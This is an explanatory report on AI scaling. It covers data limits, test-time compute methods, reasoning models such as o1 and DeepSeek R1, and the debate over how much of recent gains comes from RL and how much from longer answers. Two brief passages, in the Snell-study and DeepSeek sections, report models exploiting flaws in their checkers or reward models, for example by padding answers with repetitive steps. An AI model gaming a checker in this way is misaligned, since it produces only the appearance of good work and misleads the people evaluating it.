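Forethought is more confident about what would happen afterwards. It considers a software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI software faster and faster while the compute supply stays roughly constant. The quantity of data should not stop this, because better software needs less data to reach the same capability, and researchers can reuse a dataset in every experiment. Quality gets harder to improve once AI surpasses the best human experts, because developers can no longer rely on human skill and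 must create better examples from scratch. Coverage also suffers, because a newly invented technique has no tutorials or codebases for models to learn from.

Forethought argues that data problems would slow each step by about the same proportion. If a first step of four months and a second of one month both took 50 percent longer, they would last six months and six weeks, and progress would still accelerate. Forethought would be surprised if data problems more than doubled the total time.

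The assumption that both steps slow equally matters most when acceleration is weak. In Forethought's example, the second step would have to take more than six times as long as expected for acceleration to disappear. But if the steps would otherwise take 4 and 3.5 months, acceleration would disappear if the second slowdown were only 15 percent larger than the first. The slowdown might well grow as new techniques move further from anything in human writing.

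A reader commenting on the article raises a stronger objection. Research taste has to keep up with a changing field, so researchers must learn it from few examples, and current models learn from 100,000 to a million times as many tokens as a person processes in a lifetime. Accelerating progress may therefore be impossible until AI can learn about as efficiently as people. Forethought expects AI to match human researchers overall before then, by making up for poor taste with speed, numbers and constant checking, while people keep doing the work for which data is scarce. Whether that is enough depends on how much research relies on taste, which nobody has measured.

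For the rest of the economy, the missing data is mostly inside companies. Forethought calculates that if 1,000 people in each job recorded their work for four months, AI would have about 300 years of experience per job to learn from. Companies may refuse to share these records because a model trained on them could also serve their competitors, or they may hold out for a better price. In Forethought's example, three companies each earn $1 a year. If all three sold their data, the industry would earn $9. If only two sold, it would earn $5, and the third company would capture $4 of that. At least one company would get $3 or less from a deal among all three, so it would do better by refusing. Forethought still expects most companies in competitive industries to share their data within about a year, because a model trained exclusively for one company can preserve that company's advantage, and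 its rivals would then have to follow. Until they do, these companies have more control over their data than publishers or model providers have over theirs, because they have never released it.

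## 2024 to 2025: Reasoning models and computing at the time of answering

A developer that lacks the chips for a larger training run, or the data for a better one, can still improve a trained model's answers by letting it compute for longer on each task. Until 2024, most chatbots answered immediately, in one attempt. OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, wrote out long reasoning first and scored far higher on difficult mathematics. By then, researchers had measured several simpler ways to use this extra computation, known as test-time compute, and found that most depend on being able to tell a right answer from a wrong one.

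### Longer chains, more samples and guided search

A model can use more compute by writing out its reasoning, called a chain of thought. If it has to answer 17 × 24 immediately, it must choose the first token of the answer in a single pass through the network. If it first writes 17 × 20 = 340 and 17 × 4 = 68, it can use those results in later passes and only needs to add them. A 10,000-token chain uses about 100 times as much compute as a 100-token answer.

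The model can also attempt the same task many times. The developer can then pick the most common answer, which is called majority voting, or use a checker to score each answer. The checker can be a program, such as a set of software tests, or a reward model, which is a neural network trained to judge answers.

Guided search uses the checker before an answer is complete. In beam search, the model might write 16 possible first steps. The checker scores them, the search keeps the best four, and the model writes four continuations of each, which makes 16 again. In lookahead search, the model writes a few steps further before the checker scores anything. This should make the scores more accurate, but it takes more compute.

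The methods also differ in speed. A model has to write a chain one token after another, whereas separate chips can work on separate samples at the same time. *Faster and Better LLMs via Latency-Aware Test-Time Scaling* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared the two using a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. Longer chains needed fewer tokens to reach a given accuracy, but voting over parallel samples could reach it 1.6 times faster.

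### The arithmetic of repeated sampling

If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

With a 1 percent success rate, 100 attempts give 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 percent, and 300 attempts give 95 percent.

This applies to a single problem, and applying it to the average success rate for a whole benchmark gives too high a figure. Suppose a model has a 2 percent chance of solving each problem in half of the benchmark on any attempt, and no chance of solving the rest. Its average success rate is 1 percent, but 100 attempts at each problem would solve only 43 percent of them, and no number of attempts would solve more than 50 percent.

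The 63 percent chance of getting at least one correct answer is also useful only to someone who can recognise that answer. Among 100 attempts with a 1 percent success rate, about one will be right, and a wrong answer that appears three times will beat it in a vote. Voting works when the right answer is more common than any single wrong one. Software tests and proof checkers can identify a correct answer even if it appears only once.

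*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) tested repeated sampling on five sets of mathematics and programming tasks, with up to 10,000 samples per problem. It measured coverage, the share of problems for which at least one sample was correct.

| Model | Task | Coverage with one sample | Coverage with many samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | SWE-bench Lite (real software bugs) | 15.9% | 56% (250 samples) |
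| Gemma 2B | CodeContests (competitive programming) | 0.02% | 7.1% (10,000 samples) |
| Pythia 160M | MATH (competition problems) | 0.27% | 57% (10,000 samples) |

The best single-attempt system at the time solved 43 percent of SWE-bench Lite. Sampling a model repeatedly could cost less than using a better one. Five attempts per bug with DeepSeek's model fixed 29.6 percent of the bugs for $10.80 in total, while single attempts with GPT-4o fixed 24 percent for $39.

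Coverage c rose with the number of samples k roughly as ln c = ak^b, where a and b are negative constants fitted to the data. Fitting this curve to the two SWE-bench results gives coverage of about 16, 32 and 50 percent for 1, 10 and 100 samples, so each tenfold increase adds a similar number of percentage points. This relationship is less exact than the scaling laws for training, and it fitted some tasks badly.

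For math word problems, Brown and colleagues measured coverage by comparing samples with the known answers, which a real user would not have. Increasing the number of samples from 100 to 10,000 with Llama 3 8B on MATH raised coverage from 82.9 to 98.4 percent, but the success rate of the best practical selection method, by voting or reward model, rose only from 40.5 to 41.4 percent. Some of the extra coverage may also come from lucky guesses, because only the final answer counted. The researchers read 105 correct solutions to grade-school problems and found valid reasoning in over 90 percent, but Llama 3 8B wrote those solutions, so the finding may not hold for Pythia, a much weaker model.

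Automatic checkers make mistakes too. The tests for 11.3 percent of SWE-bench Lite problems gave inconsistent results for the same solution. The tests for 35 of 122 CodeContests problems rejected solutions that the dataset lists as correct.

### Extra inference against a larger model

Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024) asked in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally can be More Effective* whether a small model with more test-time compute could replace a larger one. They tested a version of Google's PaLM 2 on 500 MATH problems, which they sorted into five difficulty levels by how often the model solved each one in 2,048 attempts. To check solutions, they used a reward model that scored every step.

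The best method depended on the difficulty. On the two easiest levels, beam search gave worse answers as its budget grew, because it found solutions that exploited flaws in the checker, such as by padding them with repetitive steps. On the next two levels, beam search beat choosing the best of many complete answers, and on the hardest level no method helped much.

They also trained the model to revise its earlier attempts. The model turned about 38 percent of correct answers into wrong ones, so it still needed a vote or a checker to choose among the revisions. Picking the best method for each level of difficulty matched ordinary best-of-many sampling with as little as a quarter of the compute, but that figure excludes the compute used for the 2,048 attempts that measured difficulty.

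For the main comparison, they gave the small model the same total compute as a model with about 14 times as many parameters. A model M times larger costs M times as much to train and M times as much to run. If the developer keeps the small model, it can spend the whole difference on inference, which multiplies the small model's inference compute by

M + 3(M − 1)/R,

where R is the number of tokens generated over the model's lifetime divided by the number of training tokens. The 3 is the ratio of training to inference compute per token. With M = 14, the three cases they tested work out as follows:

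| Generated tokens per training token (R) | Inference compute available to the small model |
|---|---|
| 0.16 | 258 times the usual amount |
| 0.79 | 63 times |
| 22 | 16 times |

The small model generally did better on easy and medium questions, and when R was low. The larger model did better on the hardest questions and usually when R was high, because extra samples on every query add up to a lot of compute when a model is heavily used. Snell and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of compute are not interchangeable one for one.

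The comparison is limited because both models trained on the same amount of text, so the larger one did not follow the Chinchilla rule, and the larger model had only one attempt per question. A later study, *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025), reports that a 1-billion-parameter model with well-chosen search can beat a 405-billion-parameter one on MATH-500. It also found that the best method varied with the model, the checker and the difficulty. The test questions are competition problems with definite answers, so the results are weak evidence about tasks such as writing, where a checker is much harder to build.

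### An exchange rate between training and inference

In 2023, Villalobos and Atkinson estimated how much training compute a developer could trade for inference compute without changing performance. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* reproduces their results, which are converted here from orders of magnitude. The figures show the widest range over which each trade seemed to work.

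| Technique | Training compute | Inference compute |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated sampling with a cheap checker | 1,000 times less | 1,000,000 times more |
| Repeated sampling with an expensive checker | 10 times less | 28 times more |
| Tree search | 40 times less | 40 times more |
| Training a smaller model on more text | 16 times more | 5 times less |

Villalobos and Atkinson's rule of thumb was that cutting either training or inference compute by a factor of ten requires increasing the other by somewhat more than a factor of ten. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* says that ten times more inference often helps as much as 3 to 10 times more pretraining. Villalobos and Atkinson could not give a figure for chains of thought, which soon became the most important technique.

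MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* checked the rule against reasoning models. To score 70 percent on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, models trained with a tenth of the compute needed 1.6 million tokens instead of 111,300. That is about 14 times as many, or 1.2 orders of magnitude, although MIRI gives 1.4. The increase is less in FLOP than in tokens if the models with less training compute are also smaller, because each of their tokens then takes less compute.

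Epoch AI used the exchange rate to argue that laboratories should use similar amounts of compute for training and inference. Suppose a laboratory uses 1 unit for training and 100 for inference. If ten times more training would let it cut inference tenfold, it could offer the same quality with 10 + 10 = 20 units instead of 101. More generally, if multiplying training compute by 10^β cuts inference by 10^α, the plan that uses the least compute devotes a share α/(α + β) to training. The two amounts therefore differ by more than a factor of ten only if α and β do. The argument assumes that the laboratory can predict demand and can still trade training for inference at the scale where it operates.

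Even when test-time compute substitutes well for a larger model, the larger model costs more to run on every question, whereas a user can choose to spend extra test-time compute only on hard ones. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) gives the example of spending 1,000 times more on a hard mathematics problem than on a simple question.

### OpenAI's o1 and o3

Chat models could already write chains of thought when asked, but long ones tended to drift or repeat themselves. OpenAI trained o1 with RL to make better use of them. According to OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), the model learned to break hard steps into simpler ones, correct its mistakes and try another approach when the first one failed. Its accuracy rose steadily with the logarithm of the compute spent on RL and with the logarithm of the compute spent on answering. How much of the total gain came from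 each is disputed.

OpenAI reported results on the 2024 AIME, a difficult mathematics exam for American high-school students. GPT-4o solved 9.3 percent of the problems with a single sample and 13.4 percent with a majority vote over 64 samples. The figures for o1 were 74 and 83 percent. Voting alone was therefore a poor substitute for reasoning training. With 1,000 samples and a learned scoring function to choose among them, o1 reached 93 percent.

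A version of o1 with extra programming training also attempted the problems of the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics. Under the contest's limit of 50 submissions per problem, it scored 213 points when it chose submissions using tests and a learned scorer, compared with 156 when submissions were picked at random. With 10,000 submissions per problem and no selection, it scored 362, above the gold-medal threshold. The model could evidently write many correct programs that it could not identify as correct.

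ARC Prize, the organisation behind the ARC-AGI benchmark of abstract puzzles, described o1's scores there as modest compared with its results elsewhere. In December 2024 it tested an early version of OpenAI's next reasoning model, o3, which had trained on many of the public puzzles. The model scored 75.7 percent with 6 samples per puzzle and 87.5 percent with 1,024. Using 1,024 samples nearly halved the number of errors but took 172 times as much compute. ARC Prize initially estimated the cost with 6 samples at about $20 per puzzle, which implies more than $3,000 per puzzle with 1,024.

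A benchmark score for a reasoning model therefore means little unless it is reported with the amount of compute used to achieve it. However, Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* points out that the cost of reaching a fixed level of capability falls rapidly.

### How DeepSeek trained R1

OpenAI did not publish its training method, and it showed users only a summary of o1's reasoning, partly for competitive reasons. DeepSeek published much more when it released R1 in January 2025. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang et al., 2025) first describes R1-Zero, an experimental model trained with RL alone, starting from DeepSeek-V3-Base. That pretrained model had seen human-written examples of long reasoning only in its web pages and books.

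In each training step, the model attempted 32 questions 16 times each. Simple rules compared its final answers with the known solutions or ran its programs against tests, and also rewarded it for using the required format. The training procedure then gave each attempt an advantage,

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group),

and made the tokens of attempts with a positive advantage more likely. Suppose 4 of 16 attempts are correct and earn a reward of 1, while the others earn 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each correct attempt gets +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all 16 attempts are right, or all are wrong, there is no difference to learn from. The method therefore needs questions that the model can already solve some of the time.

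During training, the average score of DeepSeek's R1-Zero on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent, and majority voting raised it to 86.7 percent. Its answers grew longer throughout training without any instruction to write more, and it began to re-examine its own reasoning. Part of the rise came late, when DeepSeek doubled the maximum length to 65,536 tokens after 8,200 training steps. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) gives 71.0 percent, the figure in the first version of DeepSeek's paper, instead of 77.9.

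The RL training took little compute compared with pretraining. A post by Epoch AI and members of Google DeepMind's policy team puts it at one-fifth of the base model's pretraining compute, but the published set-up suggests the share was lower. The model made 5.3 million attempts in 10,400 steps. Even if every attempt had reached the maximum length, they would total about 210 billion tokens. Generating those tokens and training on them would take about 8N FLOP per token, where N is the 37 billion parameters V3 activates for each token. That comes to about 6 × 10²² FLOP. Pretraining on 14.8 trillion tokens took 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about 50 times more. The extra computation for long contexts would raise the RL figure, but probably not to one-fifth.

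R1-Zero's answers mixed languages and were hard to read, so DeepSeek added several training stages to produce R1. It first trained the base model on a few thousand readable examples and then applied RL, with a small reward for staying in one language. Next it had the resulting model answer many questions several times, kept only the correct and readable answers, and used them to train the base model again. A final round of RL covered general helpfulness as well as reasoning. R1 scored 79.8 percent on AIME and was much better than R1-Zero at following instructions, but it scored lower on GPQA Diamond, at 71.5 percent compared with 75.8 percent for R1-Zero.

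The method depends on checking answers reliably. Guo and colleagues avoided reward models for reasoning tasks because a model in a long RL run learns to exploit the reward model's errors. For writing and other tasks without a clear right answer, they used reward models only briefly, and they describe large-scale RL on such tasks as an open problem.

### Training smaller models for longer

The Chinchilla rule leaves out the cost of running the model. If a developer expects to generate T tokens, training and inference together take

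6ND + 2NT.

A smaller N reduces both terms, but the model then needs more training tokens to reach the same loss. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (Roberts, Cho and colleagues, 2026) credits Sardana and colleagues with extending the Chinchilla analysis in this way. The table applies the idea to the corrected Chinchilla formula. All three models have the same predicted loss as Chinchilla.

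| Parameters | Training tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | Generated tokens needed to beat the 70-billion model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.9 × 10²³ | |
| 35 billion | 3.6 trillion | 7.7 × 10²³ | 2.5 trillion |
| 17.5 billion | 29 trillion | 31 × 10²³ | 24 trillion |

Halving the model to 35 billion parameters takes 30 percent more training compute but halves the compute needed to generate each token. Epoch AI cites a statement by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that the company generated about 100 billion tokens a day. At that rate, the savings would offset the extra training compute in 25 days. The smallest model would take almost two years to use less total compute than the middle one, and its training would require nearly as much text as DeepSeek's largest training sets. Below about 11 billion parameters, no amount of text would make up for the smaller size.

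This is compatible with the finding by Snell and colleagues that heavy use favours a larger model. They held the training text fixed, so the only way to use more compute in training was to add parameters. Both results imply that a developer should use more training compute when it expects more use of the model. If it has enough text, training a small model for longer is often better than training a larger one.

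Roberts and colleagues added repeated sampling to the calculation. They extended the Chinchilla formula to

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β + G/k^γ,

where k is the number of samples and L is now based on the chance that at least one of them is correct. With a fixed inference budget, k is proportional to 1/N, so a model half the size gets twice as many attempts. This favours small models even more strongly than ordinary use does.

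The researchers fitted the law to 106 models with 5 million to 901 million parameters and tested it on eight simple tasks. At a training budget of 2.56 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, an inference budget of 2 × 10⁹ FLOP per token position allows about 27 samples from a 37-million-parameter model or one from a 901-million-parameter model. The small model was trained on about 3,100 tokens per parameter, compared with Chinchilla's 20. It solved 57.9 percent of a set of synthetic reasoning questions, while the best model trained near the Chinchilla ratio solved 18.4 percent. The heavily trained small models did better on all eight tasks, and still did better after fine-tuning on the three tasks where the researchers tried it.

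The scores assume a perfect checker, because one correct sample counts as success. On some tasks the scores were also tiny, such as 0.14 percent against 0.07 percent. The study's largest model is hundreds of times smaller than those people use for difficult reasoning, and the study did not cover long chains of thought. Developers were already overtraining small models to save on ordinary inference. Google, for example, trained its 7-billion-parameter Gemma on about 860 tokens per parameter.

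### Turning inference into training data

A developer can train a model on good answers that took many attempts to find. The developer runs the search once, and the trained model may then find similar answers in a single attempt. Ord describes this as inference during training, as opposed to inference at deployment, and cites reports that OpenAI trained o3 partly on the outputs of o1.

DeepSeek's training of R1 shows how little compute the conversion can take. The filtered dataset contained about 600,000 reasoning examples, or some 4 billion tokens. Even if DeepSeek had discarded nine answers for each one it kept, generating them all would have taken about 3 × 10²¹ FLOP, a thousandth of the compute used to pretrain V3. The same dataset, with 200,000 other examples, also improved much smaller models. According to the analysis of R1 cited above, training small models on these examples worked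 better than applying the same RL to them directly. A 32-billion-parameter model trained this way beat OpenAI's o1-mini on coding and mathematics tasks.

Generating synthetic data can take a larger share of compute when developers use the data for pretraining. Epoch AI estimates that generating it for Microsoft's phi-4 took about 25 percent as much compute as pretraining the model, though it calls this a relatively extreme case.

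A developer can also repeat the process, using the improved model to search for still better answers. This loop is known as iterated distillation and amplification. Amplification means spending extra inference to get better outputs than the model would produce unaided, and distillation then trains the model on them. The clearest example is AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017. It learned the board game Go without any human games, in a cycle of four steps:

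1. A neural network looks at a position and estimates a probability p for each move and a value v for the likely result.
2. A tree search uses these estimates to explore 1,600 continuations. The share of visits that each move receives gives a new set of probabilities, π, which is usually better than p.
3. The program plays a whole game against itself with moves chosen from π, and the rules of Go determine the result z.
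4. Training adjusts the network to reduce (z − v)² − Σ π log p, so that its first guess moves closer to the outcome of the search.

Suppose the network gives a strong move a probability of 30 percent and the search raises it to 60. Training moves the network's estimate towards 60, and the next search starts from there and can look further along the promising lines. After three days and 4.9 million games, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. Search remained valuable after a longer training run, which produced a program with an Elo rating of 5,185 with search and 3,055 using the network alone. A lead of 400 points on the Elo scale means odds of about ten to one.

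Go suits this loop unusually well because the rules determine the winner of every game without error. Mathematics with known answers and code with good tests come close. In other domains, a flawed checker lets wrong answers into the training data, and the next model may learn to produce more of them. The loop also stalls if extra inference produces nothing new, as on the hardest questions in Snell's study.

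Within these limits, training compute, data and inference compute can be partly converted into one another. A laboratory with plenty of chips but too few training examples can generate and filter its own, which turns a data shortage into extra demand for inference compute. The conversion works worst for skills that nobody can check easily, such as choosing which experiment to run. Forethought also found the fewest human records to learn from for these skills.

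## 2025 to 2026: How much of the gain comes from training and how much from longer answers

AI capabilities have improved faster since 2024, roughly when reasoning models appeared. These models get more reinforcement learning than earlier models and write much longer answers. A developer pays for the reinforcement learning once but pays for longer answers every time someone uses the model. If most of the gain comes from longer answers, better models will be expensive to use as well as to develop.

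### When progress sped up

Epoch AI looked for a change of pace in the ECI scores of 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025. It kept the 17 models that had set a new record and fitted two straight lines to their scores, joined at a single date. Of 5,000 candidate dates, 8 April 2024 gave the smallest squared errors. The record score rose by 8.3 points per year before that date and 15.5 points per year after it.

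Two lines fit any data at least as well as one, so Epoch AI also applied two statistical criteria that penalize the extra flexibility. Both favoured two lines, the first in 90 percent of 2,000 random resamplings of the records and the second in about 80 percent. Some acceleration is therefore likely, but the 90 percent interval for its size runs from 1.3-fold to 3.1-fold. Epoch AI did not test a smooth exponential curve, in which the acceleration would have no particular starting date.

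The timing does not prove that reasoning models caused the break. The 90 percent interval for its date runs from March 2023 to 19 August 2024, before OpenAI released its first reasoning models on 12 September 2024. The record score had already begun to climb by then. It rose only from 125.8 (GPT-4, March 2023) to 126.6 (Claude 3 Opus, February 2024), but Gemini 1.5 Pro reached 132.3 that May. Each of these scores is uncertain by several points.

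According to Epoch AI, METR's time horizons also began growing 40 percent faster in October 2024, a date that fits the release of o1 better. But the rate depends on the choice of tasks. In January, METR (2026) expanded its suite from 170 tasks to 228 and increased the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31.

| Models included | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, revised tasks |
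|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

For models since 2024, the estimated horizon grew tenfold a year on the original tasks and 17-fold on the revised ones. Revising the tasks lowered the estimate for the first GPT-4 by 35 percent and raised the one for GPT-5 by 55 percent. Growth accelerated on both versions, so the acceleration is more certain than its size.

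In *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), Epoch AI compared eight growth curves by how well each predicted later results from earlier ones. For ECI, METR's time horizons and an index of mathematics benchmarks, the best predictions came from fitting separate lines to reasoning models and to all others. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. Epoch AI also estimates that the highest ECI score has risen 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 for non-reasoning models. But non-reasoning models are a poor control group, because leading developers have probably put most of their effort into reasoning models since then.

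The fourth measure, based on the unusual machine-learning tasks of WeirdML, showed no acceleration. Models get only five attempts at each task and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that developers have not aimed their RL at such conditions. If so, the result fits the view that RL and longer reasoning caused the speed-up elsewhere, but WeirdML has only about a year of data from before reasoning models. The other three measures mostly cover mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers. Newsroom America reports that in METR's November 2026 tests, models still did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

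### Ord's comparison at equal length

Even if reasoning models caused the acceleration, the trend lines don't show how much came from RL and how much from longer answers, because both RL and answer length grew over the same months. In October 2025, Ord tried to separate the two effects in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* by comparing two models. He used Epoch AI's test results for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic's first reasoning model, and assumed that Anthropic had trained it from the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

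The reasoning model's score rose by a similar number of points each time its answers became ten times longer. Ord drew a straight line through these results and read off the score the model would get with answers as short as the older model's. He could then divide the total gain into two parts:

total gain = [R(t₀) − B(t₀)] + [R(t₁) − R(t₀)].

B is the older model's score, R is the reasoning model's score, t₀ is the older model's usual answer length and t₁ is the reasoning model's greatest answer length. The first bracket is the gain at equal length, which Ord attributes to RL, and the second is the gain from longer answers.

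| Benchmark | Gain at equal length | Gain from longer answers | Share from length |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 (the hardest competition problems) | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME (a practice exam) | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

On MATH, the longest answers had about 30 times as many tokens as the older model's.

Anthropic called Claude 3.7 Sonnet an "upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet", which is consistent with Ord's choice of base model but does not prove it correct. If Anthropic had also improved the pretraining, part of the gain at equal length would have come from that, and RL would have contributed even less, which would strengthen Ord's conclusion.

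The use of a straight line is a weaker part of Ord's analysis. Claude 3.7 Sonnet writes two to three times as much as the older model even with extended thinking switched off, so Ord had to extend the line to lengths that nobody had tested. Scores cannot fall below zero, so the true curve must flatten near the bottom, where a straight line gives too low a score. This matters most for the mock AIME. Ord also tried S-shaped curves, and the gain from RL was still substantially smaller than the gain from length.

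The split also depends on which change is added first. Ord adds RL first and then length. To reverse the order, he would need the older model's score with answers 30 times longer, which he does not have. If the extra length did not help the older model, the reverse order would credit RL with all 34 points gained on MATH. That may be close to the truth. On AIME, voting over 64 samples raised GPT-4o's score by only about 4 points, while o1 beat it by about 65 points when each had a single sample. Ord also says that RL taught the model to use long answers productively. His figures are therefore best read as showing how much of the gain a user has to keep paying for, not how much would have happened without RL.

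### Why another estimate came out at half each

Anson Ho and Arden Berg of Epoch AI studied the same pair of Claude models in August 2025 and attributed about half of the gain to training and half to longer answers. They measured gains in pretraining compute instead of percentage points. They fitted an S-curve relating pretraining compute to benchmark scores within one family of models, and used it to estimate how much pretraining compute an ordinary model would need to match the reasoning model. They divided that by the pretraining compute of the model from which the reasoning model was built. The gain on GPQA Diamond was about ninefold for o1 over GPT-4o and around tenfold for the Claude pair, though the Claude estimate ranged from no gain to a hundredfold.

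With thinking switched off, Claude 3.7 Sonnet achieved about half of this gain on a logarithmic scale. If the total gain is tenfold, training contributed about threefold and longer thinking another threefold. But Ho and Berg attributed the non-thinking version's whole gain to training, although its answers were already two to three times longer than the older model's.

This explains much of the disagreement. On MATH, Ord attributes 28 points to a thirtyfold increase in answer length, or about 19 points per tenfold increase, so doubling or tripling the length would add 6 to 9 points. Crediting those points to training instead would raise training's share of the gain from 18 percent to between 34 and 44 percent, not far from half.

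Both estimates rest mainly on one pair of models, and the gains vary widely by task. Ho and Berg found essentially no improvement from reasoning on about 10 percent of the benchmarks they examined. Reasoning models did little better at writing fiction or guessing where a photo was taken. Ord points out that AI companies could easily repeat his analysis for newer models. Outsiders can't, because they don't know what else changed between one model and the next.

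### The cost of scaling RL

*How Well Does RL Scale?* by Ord also compares the gains from increasing RL compute and inference compute, using two charts that OpenAI published when it announced o1. One plots accuracy on AIME against RL compute, and the other plots it against inference compute. OpenAI removed the numbers from the compute axes, but both cover about a hundredfold range on a logarithmic scale. A hundredfold increase in inference compute raised accuracy from about 20 to 80 percent, or 30 percentage points per tenfold increase. A hundredfold increase in RL compute raised it from about 33 to 66 percent, or 16.5 points per tenfold increase.

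At that rate, going from 20 to 80 percent would take 3.6 tenfold increases in RL, which Ord rounds to four. Matching 100 times more inference would therefore take about 10,000 times more RL. In a later OpenAI chart that also includes o3, accuracy rose from about 26 to 88 percent over a 10,000-fold increase in RL, which supports the rounding. Converting the scores to log-odds, which allows for the flattening near 0 and 100 percent, gives almost exactly the same ratio of two tenfold increases in RL for each one in inference.

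The charts may even overstate the gain from RL. DeepSeek's R1-Zero wrote longer answers as RL training continued. If o1 did the same, some of the improvement on OpenAI's RL chart came from longer answers.

Developers scaled RL anyway because it started out cheap. If RL uses a fraction r of the compute used for pretraining, ten times more RL multiplies total training compute by

(1 + 10r)/(1 + r).

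| RL compute as a share of pretraining | Total training compute after ten times more RL |
|---|---|
| 1% | 1.09 times |
| 10% | 1.8 times |
| 100% | 5.5 times |

By Ord's rule, each of these steps improves a model about as much as letting it write three times as many tokens. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) puts R1-Zero's RL compute at 3.75 percent of its pretraining compute. A chart from xAI suggested that Grok 4 had reached 100 percent by July 2025. Ord expected other leading developers to get there soon and thought that cheap RL scaling would end with one more tenfold increase. He estimates that an improvement as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would take about a million times more RL compute, which he considers infeasible.

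The point at which RL stops being worthwhile also depends on how much people use the model. Suppose a developer spends one unit of compute on pretraining, r units on RL and one unit on inference. Making every answer 3.2 times as long adds 2.2 units, while using ten times as much RL adds 9r. Scaling RL takes less compute as long as r is below about 24 percent of pretraining compute. If inference takes ten units instead, that threshold rises to 2.4 times pretraining compute. Much more RL can therefore be worthwhile for a popular model than Ord's comparison of training compute suggests, provided the developer has enough chips and users want the better answers most of the time.

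### Epoch AI's reply and the ScaleRL study

In February 2026, Epoch AI replied that the evidence for the 10,000-fold figure is weak, because Ord had read slopes from a few points on charts without numbered axes. It also expected RL to have become more efficient since o1 and o3, because OpenAI had little reason to economize on RL while it was a small part of the total cost, and developers have since built better and more varied training tasks. Epoch AI agreed that RL helps largely by making longer outputs useful, but said it also lets models do some tasks that they couldn't do before with any amount of inference.

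As evidence that methods matter, Epoch AI cited the study by Khatri and colleagues. Their recipe, ScaleRL, improved more than twice as steeply as GRPO, the RL method that DeepSeek used for R1. They spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours training models, mostly one with 8 billion parameters, to solve mathematics problems. They then measured the share of attempts that succeeded on 1,000 problems they had held back from training, and fitted the curve

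success rate = R₀ + (A − R₀)/(1 + (C_mid/C)^B).

R₀ is the starting success rate, C is the RL compute, and A is the ceiling that the rate approaches. C_mid is the compute needed to reach half of the possible gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. A curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of the largest run closely predicted the next 50,000.

In one set of experiments, B was about 2 for ScaleRL. With that value, a model makes 20 percent of its possible gain by half of C_mid, 80 percent by twice C_mid and 99 percent by ten times C_mid. A developer who keeps the same model, problems and recipe will therefore soon see little further improvement, and must raise the ceiling to get more.

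Khatri and colleagues found several ways to raise the ceiling. Calculating the network's last layer with greater numerical precision raised it from 52 to 61 percent in an early version of the recipe. Allowing answers of 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 slowed learning at first but raised the ceiling. A larger model, Llama 4 Scout, overtook the 8-billion-parameter model with a sixth of the RL compute the smaller model used.

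These results are evidence against a fixed exchange rate between RL and inference, because the return on RL depends on the recipe and on how close the model is to its ceiling. They also support part of Ord's argument, since longer answers were one of the ways to raise the ceiling. The larger model's advantage suggests that pretraining and RL are complements, so a developer whose model has stopped improving with RL may make further gains by pretraining a larger model and applying RL to that. But the experiments used far less compute than o3 and tested models on problems similar to those in training.

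More recent work has not produced a general law. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested both S-curves and straight lines against the logarithm of RL compute. The early part of a run predicted the rest better for some training problems and test subjects than for others.

For *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026), Zheng, Lyle and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained agents to play two computer games. The agents' average scores did not follow a smooth trend, so the researchers compared agents in pairs on the same game levels and counted the higher score as a win. Over a hundredfold increase in compute, Elo ratings based on these wins rose by 241 points in one game and 224 in the other for each tenfold increase. At that rate, an agent wins about four in five comparisons with one trained on a tenth of the compute. The researchers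 nevertheless doubt that every reinforcement learning task has a scaling law. No published result for language models yet confirms or replaces Ord's 10,000-fold figure.

### The falling cost of a fixed level of capability

Epoch AI also objected that the cost of long answers may not last. On FrontierMath, a set of very difficult math problems, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score around 27 percent in April 2025. By December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million for the same score. Its tokens were more expensive, so the total cost fell only about threefold, equivalent to fivefold a year.

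Epoch AI very roughly estimates that the price of a given level of AI performance generally falls 5- to 10-fold each year. *The Price of Progress* (2025) reports the same range for frontier models on tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and software engineering. Prices fall partly because developers distil large models into smaller ones, teach models to reason more concisely and run them on better chips. Competition also affects prices, so these figures do not measure changes in compute alone.

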